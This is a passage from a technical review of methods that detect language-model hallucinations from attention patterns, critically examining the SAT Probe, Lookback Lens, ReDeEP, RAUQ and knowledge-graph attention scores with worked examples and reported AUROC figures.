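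Some of the results where attention did best may be due more to the questions than to attention. The citizenship prompts have the awkward form "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from". The model may spread its probability over several ways of continuing the sentence, which would make confidence a poor guide to whether it has the fact. The 0.98 on mother tongue is also odd, because all three models answered 46% to 48% of these questions correctly, while accuracy on birth years rose with model size from 18% to 66%. The errors on mother tongue may therefore have a common cause other than missing knowledge, such as a kind of answer that the exact-match rule rejects. A probe could learn to recognize the names that lead to such answers.

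The researchers also trained a combined predictor on the attention weights, with confidence as one more feature. On headquarters questions with the 7B model, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.77 for confidence alone and 0.75 for attention alone, so the two signals contained different information. On birth years, it scored the same as confidence alone at all three model sizes, so attention added nothing measurable. On citizenship with the 70B model, it scored 0.70, below the 0.78 for attention alone. That predictor had more than 5,000 features but fewer than 1,000 training questions, so it may have overfit.

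Confidence is a single number for the whole answer, so it can't show which requirement the model missed. The SAT Probe can, but how well it does so varies by requirement. For books with the 7B model, it predicted whether the author was right with an AUROC of 0.84 and whether the dates were right with an AUROC of 0.71. With the 70B model, its AUROC was 0.88 for predicting whether a word would start with the required letter, but only 0.60 for predicting whether a person had won a Nobel Prize.

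The paper states that attention weights work better in the probe than the lengths of the attention contributions, but on single-entity questions, contributions did better in 8 of the 21 comparisons, weights did better in 2, and the rest were ties. The largest gap was on citizenship with the 7B model, where contributions scored 0.76 and weights scored 0.71. On questions with two requirements, weights did better in 7 of 9 comparisons, so neither measure is clearly better overall.

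### Whether popularity explains the result

A model's training data usually contains more about famous people, so the model answers questions about them more accurately. If the model also attends more to famous names, low attention will predict errors even if attention is unrelated to accuracy among equally famous people.

Suppose a model answers one question about each of 50 famous players and 50 obscure ones. The attention weight is always 0.12 on famous names and 0.04 on obscure names. The model answers correctly for 40 of the famous players and 5 of the obscure ones. Over all 100 questions, attention separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, because most right answers concern famous players and most wrong ones concern obscure players. Among the famous players alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because attention is the same for right and wrong answers.

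Yuksekgonul and colleagues partly addressed this by testing popularity as a predictor on its own. For birth years with the 7B model, popularity had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for attention. Attention did better in all twelve comparisons on the Wikidata datasets, by between 0.01 (football teams) and 0.18 (films), both with the 70B model. The advantage shrank when they trained a single probe on all seven single-entity datasets. On football teams with the 70B model, this shared probe scored 0.71 and popularity 0.76, although the paper describes the shared probe as better than popularity.

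Site links are a crude measure of how often a name appeared in the training data, which the researchers could not search. Attention may do better than site links because it more accurately reflects the model's familiarity with a name. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, found evidence that a model's internal values contain a measure of this familiarity. Using only the vectors at an entity's name, they predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about that entity. Their predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.60 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.32 for popularity. Their probe also did better than a baseline that used attention. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets internal signals of this kind as familiarity, not truth.

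A model can also be familiar with a name without having stored the fact in question. It may have read thousands of pages about a player but very few that give his mother's name. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared the popularity of the question's entity, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two appear together. The last had the strongest relationship with accuracy after controlling for the other two. Roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. A count of site links for the question's entity captures neither effect.

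Comparing attention in right and wrong answers about equally popular players would directly test whether popularity explains the difference in attention, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not report such a comparison. If attention still differed, popularity as measured by site links could not be the whole explanation.

Language models without attention also make errors about obscure subjects. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Both models had 2.8 billion parameters and the same training data. Each answered only 3 of 200 questions about obscure facts correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions. The obvious explanation for these shared errors is that neither model had learned the facts. But both models answered so few questions correctly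 that the experiment could hardly have detected a smaller effect of attention on recall.

Even if familiarity with the entity explains the correlation between attention and accuracy, attention can still help users decide which answers to double-check. But this confound is a serious problem for the claim that an answer is wrong because the model failed to use the name. If familiarity explains the correlation, forcing the model to attend more to an obscure name would not help, because the model has little stored information to retrieve.

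### Limits of the probe as evidence

The SAT Probe's fitted coefficients can be negative, so a high AUROC does not show that more attention accompanies right answers. In the three-head example, one more standard deviation of attention to "Ernest Hemingway" in the third head would lower the author's probability from 0.81 to 0.66. A real probe could learn a negative coefficient for, say, a head that responds to unusual spellings, which are more common in the names of obscure players. The paper reports the probe's performance but not how many of its coefficients were positive, so its evidence that attention rises with correctness comes from the charts of total attention.

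The probe also scored many questions as safe that the model got wrong. With the 7B model, only 18% of all birth-year answers were right, so even a perfect ranking would have left 10% wrong among the fifth of questions with the best scores. The probe left 47% wrong in that group, and confidence left 46%. With the more accurate 70B model, the share of errors in the best-scoring fifth fell to 6% for the attention probe and 1% for confidence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes attends to the required entity and still fails.

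The probe also needs the required tokens to be marked in advance, which another model can now do for simple questions. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a manual check found that GPT-4o marked the subject of a question with 99.92% accuracy and the property the question asks about with 95.83% accuracy. These figures are for short question-and-answer pairs, not long requests that also contain irrelevant names.

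### Results on later models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the ten-dataset test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest retest is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, both from 2024, on 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

Cheang and colleagues' main change was to divide the errors into two groups. In one, the model has stored little about the person and produces a plausible guess, such as a city of birth. In the other, it draws on a real but misleading association. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. To separate the groups, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They put an error in the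 second group if the change was larger than the average change for right answers.

They then trained a separate probe to distinguish each group of errors from correct answers. The attention probe used the attention weights from the last prompt token to the name, as the SAT Probe does. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Errors with little dependence on the name | Errors that depend on the name |
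|---|---|---|
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Vector at the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Attention detected the guesses very well but the misleading associations only slightly better than chance. In the middle layers, the name's attention contributions were about as long for errors based on an association as for right answers, and consistently shorter for guesses. Cheang and colleagues conclude that strong attention to a name shows that the model is recalling something about it, whether true or false.

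Part of this result is unsurprising because they used attention to sort the errors into the two groups. An attention probe should do well on errors selected for weak dependence on the name and badly on those selected for strong dependence. However, they did not use popularity to sort the errors, and its AUROC falls just as sharply between the groups, so the sorting alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

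Only 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors depended on the name, which helps explain how a detector can miss nearly all such errors and still have a good overall score. The share was about 1% for the least popular of three groups of people and 29% for the most popular. An attention-based detector would therefore be least reliable for the people whom users are most likely to ask about.

Evidence from other models supports the original direction of the effect. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) measured attention from the answer's position to hand-marked constraint tokens in six models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Attention was higher in correct runs than in incorrect ones, with rank-biserial correlations of 0.35 to 0.43, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The measure is a plain average over heads, so negative coefficients cannot explain the result. The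 paper does not claim that the shift in attention causes the right answer.

Two studies from 2026 found the opposite relationship for other kinds of tokens. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. The right answer is yes, since the question is about the user's belief. In all ten models, average attention to the false claim was higher when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Strong attention to the claim may occur when the model judges whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it.

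*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) added instructions to math problems and tracked seven models' attention to them. At most steps of the answer, the models attended more to the instructions when they failed than when they succeeded. The study suggests that the instructions drew attention away from the reasoning the problem required. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed extending their method to instructions, which they also count as constraints. On problems like these, a detector that treats weak attention as a warning would flag wrong answers less often than right ones.

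## Attention to supplied passages when the answer should come from them

When the prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it without having stored anything about the person or company in the question. Familiarity with a name, which complicates the results on answers from memory, should therefore matter less here, and weak attention to the passage should be a more direct sign of hallucination. The evidence only partly supports this. Detectors based on attention to the passage find many contextual hallucinations, but a model can also attend to the right part of a passage and then write something else.

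### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested the idea mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat. For each head, they compared the average attention on prompt tokens with the average attention on the answer so far. If $\bar{\alpha}_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\bar{\alpha}_{\text{answer}}$ are these two averages, the head's lookback ratio at that point in the answer is

$$r=\frac{\bar{\alpha}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{\alpha}_{\text{prompt}}+\bar{\alpha}_{\text{answer}}}$$

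A ratio of 0.5 means that an average prompt token gets as much weight as an average answer token.

The formula divides tokens into only two groups, context and answer, so the opening marker counts as context. Suppose a head puts 0.70 of its attention weight on the marker, 0.10 on the rest of a 300-token prompt and 0.20 on 20 answer tokens. The ratio is 0.21. Moving 0.10 from the marker to the answer lowers the ratio to 0.13, even though attention to the passage has not changed.

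Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over the tokens in a stretch of text. A logistic regression then uses the 1,024 averages to estimate the probability that the passage supports the text.

For training data, Llama 2 7B Chat summarized 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and answered 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, and the one containing the answer was always between two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. Human evaluators agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers, although they saw its judgment before giving their own. The researchers decided against an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the false responses and people wrote the true ones, because a classifier could have learned to tell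 GPT-3.5's writing from human writing.

They compared the lookback ratios with a classifier that used the model's internal vectors. The table gives the AUROC of both, with vectors from layer 28. "Marked" means they gave the classifier the spans GPT-4o had separated. "Windows" means it judged every run of eight tokens.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ratios, marked | Vectors, marked | Ratios, windows | Vectors, windows |
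|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The results for marked spans are probably too favorable, because the supported and unsupported spans differ in length and position as well as in truth. An unsupported span was the exact phrase that GPT-4o picked out, which could be a single name or amount, while a supported span could be an entire answer or everything before the first error. The windows are the more realistic test, because users don't know in advance where the errors are. On windows, a classifier moved to a new task had an AUROC of only 0.66. That was still better than the vectors, which did very well on the task they were trained on but little better than guessing on the other.

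### Heads with the opposite sign

A higher lookback ratio predicted supported text in some heads (positive coefficients) and unsupported text in others (negative coefficients), which suggests that hallucination does not simply mean too little attention to the passage. When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on questions and tested it on marked spans in summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.75, and the 100 with the most negative gave 0.74. The 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.83, close to the 0.85 for all heads.

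In one answer, the model added the unsupported phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". While it wrote this phrase, the ratio dropped in the strongest positive heads and rose slightly in the negative ones, so averaging the ratio over all heads would cancel part of the signal. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads ground the answer in the prompt, while the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself.

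Heads in matching positions behave differently in different models, so a classifier trained on one model needs its inputs converted before it can work on another. Chuang and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on text written by the 7B model, then fitted a linear regression to predict the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. With this mapping, a classifier trained on the 7B model detected marked errors in the 13B model's answers to questions with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself.

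### Choosing among eight continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the model's output. All candidates for the next token share the same attention weights, so the classifier cannot distinguish between them. The model therefore samples eight continuations of eight tokens each. The classifier scores each continuation by its average lookback ratios, and the method adds the best-scoring one to the answer, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

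The classifier was trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and this method was tested on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries. The share of supported summaries rose by 9.6 percentage points, from 49.0% to 58.6%. Using a text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples instead gave 59.0%, while classifiers based on internal vectors did no better than ordinary generation. The gain with the 13B model was smaller, at 3.2 percentage points.

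On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the vector classifiers reached 73.0% to 73.9%, so most of that gain does not depend on attention. The baseline answer was generated without sampling, so a random choice among the eight continuations would be a useful control. The method can't help when all eight continuations are wrong.

The XSum result is good evidence that the lookback ratio helps identify unsupported text in a new dataset. It does not show that low attention to the passage causes the errors, because the method selects text without changing the attention mechanism.

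### When memory overrides the passage

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) proposed a different main cause in *ReDeEP*. They argued that the model usually attends to the relevant text but loses the information before producing the answer, while feed-forward parts of later layers add too much from memory. They measured the model's use of the passage and of its memory separately.

The external context score concerns copying heads, which tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. For each answer token $n$, the researchers take the 10% of passage tokens with the largest weights in a head. They average the last-layer vectors of those tokens and compute the cosine similarity with the answer token's own last-layer vector:

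$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}=\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n^{L}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_n^{L}\rVert},\qquad \mathbf{e}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbf{x}_j^{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of selected passage tokens and $L$ is the last layer. The score is high when the model writes something similar in meaning to what the head attended to.

The score uses attention weights only to rank the passage tokens. A head that puts 50% of its weight on the passage gets the same score as one that puts 0.5% there, if both select the same tokens. Attention to the opening marker therefore does not distort the score, but the score also does not measure how much attention the passage received.

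The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward part changes the prediction. The researchers convert the vectors entering and leaving that part into next-token probabilities, as if each vector were the model's final output. They then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is 0 when the sets are identical.

For example, suppose a passage says a company was founded in 2001, but the model learned 1998 in training. Before a feed-forward part, the probabilities are 0.7 for "2001" and 0.3 for "1998". Afterward, they are 0.2 and 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.19 bits. But the divergence is symmetric, so a feed-forward part that raised "2001" from 0.2 to 0.7 would get the same score. The measure therefore can't show whether a feed-forward part favors the model's memory or the passage.

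Sun and colleagues also examined truthful responses that the model could have given from memory, without the passage. These still had lower parametric knowledge scores than hallucinated responses, which fits this reading. A low score may simply mean that the feed-forward parts had little to change.

The detector, also called ReDeEP, subtracts one score from the other for each token and averages the result over the response:

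$$\mathcal{H}(t)=\sum_{l\in F}\mathcal{P}_t^{l}-\beta\sum_{(l,h)\in C}\mathcal{E}_t^{l,h}$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the parametric knowledge score, $F$ the chosen set of feed-forward parts, and $C$ the chosen set of copying heads. The researchers used validation data to set $\beta$ and the sizes of both sets. These settings varied widely. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the detector used 3 heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward parts, so it was not limited to late layers.

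For each chunk of the response, a second version of the detector finds the passage chunk with the highest average attention, then uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the two are.

### How well the two scores work

Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and other texts in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. The table gives the AUROC for each score alone and for both together.

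| Model | Version | External context score | Parametric knowledge score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Token | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chunk | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | Token | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chunk | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Token | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chunk | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Adding the parametric knowledge score to the external context score gained 0.01 to 0.02 in the token version and 0.04 to 0.10 in the chunk version. The external context score was the stronger of the two on this dataset. On a second dataset, Dolly, the parametric knowledge score was stronger for the chunk version with Llama 3 8B, reaching 0.73 alone, compared with 0.62 for the external context score.

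The best competing methods on RAGTruth scored 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71 for the three models, so ReDeEP's lead was small for the two Llama 2 models. Its advantage over plain confidence is harder to judge because the paper reports the same results for the 7B and 13B models on several related methods, including perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is under that model's own predictions. At least one set of those figures is probably a copying mistake.

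In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The difference was larger in heads that copy more, with a correlation of 0.41, but its presence in almost every head suggests that the score partly reflects how closely a response resembles the passage in general. Replacing the attended tokens with random passage tokens would show how much attention adds.

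Sun and colleagues' main support for their account of attention is a separate check of hallucinated responses by Llama 2 7B. They split each passage into spans and found the span that the model attended to most, on average, while writing the false phrase. Then they asked GPT-4o whether that span could support the existence of the conflict. It could in 77.5% of cases, so by this measure the model attended to the wrong place in fewer than a quarter of the errors.

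However, that percentage has no baseline. The check covered no truthful responses, so it cannot show whether attention reaches the right span less often when the model errs. If a passage had only three spans, a random choice would be right a third of the time. A span can also contain several names and dates, and the check does not show which ones the model attended to. Most of these errors probably did not come from ignoring the passage, but the check does not establish that they came from memory.

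### Attention to the previous token

Lookback Lens requires labeled data for training, and ReDeEP requires it for choosing settings. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that attention to the immediately preceding token can signal hallucination without a trained classifier.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 had attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, but its attention to that token dropped sharply at "falcon".

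Their method, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), selects the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence value $c_t$ for each answer token:

$$c_1=p_1,\qquad c_t=\lambda p_t+(1-\lambda)\,a_{t,t-1}\,c_{t-1}\quad\text{for }t>1$$

$p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $a_{t,t-1}$ is the selected head's attention weight from token $t$ to the one before it. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the token's own probability counts. Low confidence in one token lowers the confidence in the next, even if the model gave the next token a high probability.

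Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the second token gives a weight of 0.6 to the first, the second token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59. If the third token gives a weight of 0.2 to the second, the third token's confidence is 0.15, compared with 0.34 for a weight of 0.6.

For each layer, the uncertainty of an answer with $T$ tokens is

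$$u=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log c_t$$

and RAUQ takes the highest value among the middle layers. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes attention entirely and leaves the logarithm of perplexity.

Attention adds information, since removing the attention weight from RAUQ's recurrence lowered the method's average score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.41 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. But RAUQ's average AUROC across four models and three kinds of task was only slightly higher than perplexity's, at 0.716 against 0.710.

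This signal has little to do with the entities in a question. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared attention to each of the six preceding tokens and found a substantial difference between right and wrong answers only for the nearest two. Removing prompt tokens from a related attention score improved it from 0.07 to 0.10 on the same scale. They suggest that attention to the previous token reflects how naturally the new token follows from it. RAUQ also tends to miss wrong answers that repeat common misconceptions, which made up most of the wrong answers it rated as safe on one dataset.

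### Errors from memory and errors against a passage

Hajji and colleagues kept the recurrence but tried replacing attention to the previous token with broader averages. They compared three versions of the attention term, where $m$ is the number of input tokens.

| Version | Attention term for answer token $t$ |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Weight on the preceding token |
| All past tokens | Mean weight over all $m+t-1$ earlier tokens |
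| Input tokens | Mean weight over the $m$ input tokens |

They expected the input version to work best when the answer should come from a passage.

Their six models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo, Falcon 10B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For factual errors, they used questions based on Wikipedia and questions about entities that do not exist. For contextual hallucinations, they used passages that did not contain the answer, contradicted well-known facts, or contradicted themselves. They added three ordinary question-answering datasets for the overall comparison.

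Hajji and colleagues also tested methods that sample several answers, using ten samples per question. The best known of these methods, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy to the two ReDeEP scores.

Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC on factual errors, ahead of every attention-based method. The sampling methods did poorly on contextual hallucinations, where the versions of RAUQ that average over the input or all past tokens did best. The paper shows these comparisons in charts, but gives exact figures for Qwen 2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages. The table compares these with the model's results on all datasets combined.

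| Method | Self-contradictory passages | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore (sampling) | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy (sampling) | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| RAUQ, previous token | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RAUQ, all past tokens, mean of heads | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Sampling reveals missing knowledge because a model that has to guess tends to guess differently each time. Ten guesses at an obscure player's birth year, for example, are likely to disagree. But sampling can miss errors in how a model uses a supplied passage. If the passage gives two founding years for a company, the model may choose the first one every time. Semantic entropy is then zero, even though the model should have pointed out the contradiction. Semantic entropy is also zero if the model ignores the passage and repeats the same remembered fact every time.

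The combined results for all datasets are less informative about individual answers. With Mistral 7B, questions about nonexistent entities received high uncertainty scores and answerable questions low ones. Unanswerable questions fell between them, but the signal was weaker within their dataset. A method can therefore get a good combined AUROC partly by distinguishing between datasets.

### What the input average measures

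The formulas suggest a different explanation for the results on self-contradictory passages, which seem to favor attention. The paper numbers tokens inconsistently. It counts both tokens from the start of the answer in the weight from token $t$ to token $t-1$, but counts the attended tokens from the start of the prompt in the averages. If all positions count from the start of the prompt, answer token $t$ is at position $m+t$. The weights in its row sum to 1, so the all-past average depends only on the length of the text and the weight the token puts on itself. If the average instead used the row that produced token $t$, at position $m+t-1$, it would equal exactly $1/(m+t-1)$ and depend only on length.

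With a long input, both averages are close to zero, so the confidence $c_t$ is almost exactly $\lambda p_t$ for every token except the first, which keeps its full probability in RAUQ's original definition. The uncertainty becomes

$$u\approx-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t+\frac{T-1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The first term is the logarithm of perplexity. The second depends only on $\lambda$ and the number of tokens in the answer. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer gets an uncertainty of 1.03 and a ten-token answer gets 1.67, although their perplexity is the same.

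This could explain why both versions reached an AUROC of 0.72 on self-contradictory passages with one selected head per layer, while perplexity reached 0.50. If wrong answers to these questions were usually longer than right ones, the length term would raise the AUROC even if attention contributed nothing. Hajji and colleagues do not state how they treated the first token. But if they had multiplied its probability by $\lambda$ too, the extra term would be the same for every answer, and the answers would be ranked nearly as they are by perplexity.

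They also tuned $\lambda$ to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for evaluation, which would have tuned the strength of the length term too. Testing answer length alone as a predictor would show how much of the result length explains.

### The right passage but the wrong entity

Even an accurate measure of attention to the passage would miss some errors. Suppose a passage gives the founding years of two companies, 1994 for Alder and 2001 for Birch. A user asks when Birch was founded, but the model attends to "1994" and gives that year.

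The lookback ratio can be high because the model is drawing on the passage, and the external context score can be high because the model wrote the same year it attended to. The parametric knowledge score can be low because nothing from memory had to override the passage. RAUQ's input version counts attention to "1994" and "2001" equally, and its original version counts only attention to the previous token. All of these methods could therefore rate the answer as safe.

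Detecting this error requires comparing the attention on "Birch" and "2001" with the attention on "Alder" and "1994". It also requires knowing which year belongs to which company, which can't be determined from the total or average attention on the passage.

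## Comparing the structure of attention with the structure of the evidence

Some question-answering systems already have a record of which year belongs to which company. They retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Conspiracy, release year, 2001", and list the triples in the prompt. Researchers who also have the correct answer can work out which triples lead from the question to it and measure the attention on those triples. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucinated answers came with slightly more of this attention, although one would expect less.

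### Attention to the facts that lead to the answer

Li and colleagues took the questions that need only one fact from MetaQA, a set of questions about films. For each question, they found the shortest path of triples from the entities in the question to the correct answer. They added related triples to make a list of 20, then gave the list and the question to Llama 2 7B Chat. They counted an answer as truthful if it matched the correct answer exactly or had a word-overlap score (F1) of at least 0.3.

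Their path reliance degree (PRD) is the attention mass on the path minus the attention mass on everything else, averaged over all layers, heads and answer tokens:

$$\text{PRD}=\underset{l,\,h,\,i\in A}{\text{mean}}\left(m_{i,S}^{l,h}-m_{i,\bar{S}}^{l,h}\right)$$

$A$ is the set of answer tokens, $m_{i,S}$ the mass that answer token $i$ puts on the path triples, and $m_{i,\bar{S}}$ the mass it puts on all other tokens. The result lies between −1 and 1.

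The semantic alignment score (SAS) does not use attention weights. It compares each answer token's vector from a late layer, $\mathbf{h}_t$, with a vector $\mathbf{g}_T$ for each triple $T$, and keeps the best match:

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{g}_T)$$

The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the path triples and some of their neighbors. SAS, like the external context score in ReDeEP, is meant to show whether the model used the content of the evidence in its answer.

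Suppose the question is what year *Conspiracy* came out, the path is the single triple above, and the answer has two tokens. In a model with one head, the first answer token puts 0.6 of its weight on the triple and the second puts 0.8. The differences are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the PRD is 0.4. If the best cosines for the two tokens are 0.5 and 0.4, the SAS is 0.45. Because the best match can be any triple in the set, an answer that resembles a neighboring fact can score as high as one that resembles the needed fact.

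Across 5,000 answers, average PRD was 0.18 standard deviations higher for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones, and average SAS was 0.60 standard deviations lower. Li and colleagues interpret the higher PRD as over-reliance, in which the model uses the shortest path as a shortcut and neglects other relevant facts. This explanation would make more sense for questions that need several facts. Here the path contains the one fact the question asks for, so it is hard to see what the model should have attended to instead.

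### Whether the numbers support over-reliance

Li and colleagues also split the answers at the median of each score and computed the hallucination rate in each of the four groups.

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

More attention to the path went with nearly twice as many hallucinations among answers that aligned well with the triples, but half as many among the others. The paper's explanation for the 22.2% is that the model spread its attention widely without absorbing the facts. That may be so, but it means that low attention to the path was the worse sign among the less aligned answers, where most of the hallucinations probably occurred.

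The table may reverse the overall result. If the four groups were equal in size, 10.2% of the high-PRD answers and 13.6% of the low-PRD answers would be hallucinations. The correlation of −0.26 between the two scores suggests that the high-high and low-low cells each held roughly 21% of the answers. The rates would then be about 10.3% and 12.2%, so hallucinations would still be more common in the half with less attention to the path. A few hallucinated answers with very high PRD could make the difference in means point the other way, but that would be weak support for a general claim about over-reliance.

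The overall hallucination rates are also inconsistent. The effect sizes and test statistics together imply that about 7% of the 5,000 answers were hallucinations. The rates in the table imply about 11%, and at least 8% however the answers were split at the medians. The two analyses may have used different labels or samples, or one of them may contain an error.

The PRD values are surprisingly high. If the path and non-path tokens together make up the whole prompt and answer so far, the path's share of the attention is (1 + PRD)/2. The median PRD of 0.727 then means that 86% of the attention goes to the path, which usually has two to four of the 20 triples. In a Llama model, attention averaged over all heads should go mostly to the attention sink. The calculation may have counted the opening marker as part of the path or left it out, but Li and colleagues do not explain the figure.

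PRD also sums attention weights without correcting for the number of tokens. A question with four correct answers has at least four path triples, so its path will tend to receive more attention than a path with one triple. The number of correct answers also affects how easily a response reaches the required word overlap. PRD may therefore reflect the type of question as much as the model's use of the evidence.

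PRD alone barely detected hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC of classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on different features.

| Features | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PRD, SAS and surface cues | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Most of the detector's success came from the surface cues, which include the response's length, its number of commas and question marks, how often words repeat, and whether it begins with the prefix "ans:" that the prompt asked for. A response with many commas may be a long list, and a response without the prefix may fail the matching rule because of its format. A classifier that used only the surface cues would have shown how much PRD and SAS add, but the paper does not include one.

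The detector also couldn't work on a new question, because the path depends on the correct answer. SAS has the same problem, since its set of triples starts from the path. This dependence would be acceptable in an experiment on how models use evidence, but the AUROC in that experiment was close to chance. Total attention to the needed fact, averaged over every head, is probably a poor predictor of whether the model will use it. A classifier with a separate coefficient for each head might find a signal that is lost in the average.

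### Tracing contributions instead of attention

Attention to a triple is only the first step in using it. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the later steps too. They built attribution graphs, in which each node is a token at some layer and each arrow shows how much one token contributed to another on the way to the answer.

To build a graph, they first choose a target, the model's score for a particular output token. They then replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a trained substitute that expresses the layer's output as the sum of a small number of active units. Finally, they hold the attention weights and normalization terms at their values from the original run. This makes each unit's effect on later units and on the target linear, so they can add up the contributions for every pair of tokens.

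In the earlier example with two companies, the word "Birch" in the question should help a head select "2001" rather than "1994". A graph built with attention held fixed would include the content the head copied from "2001", but it would leave out the influence of "Birch" on that selection, because this influence works through the attention weights. A small contribution from a question entity in such a graph therefore does not prove that the model ignored the entity.

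Guo and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. For each dataset, the researchers compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers on six measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Right answers, compared with wrong |
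|---|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Most steps in any chain of arrows | Longer |
| Average degree | Arrows per node | Higher |
| Edge density | Share of possible arrows that exist | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no arrows | Lower |
| Branch triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
| Maximum PageRank | Importance of the most central node | Lower |

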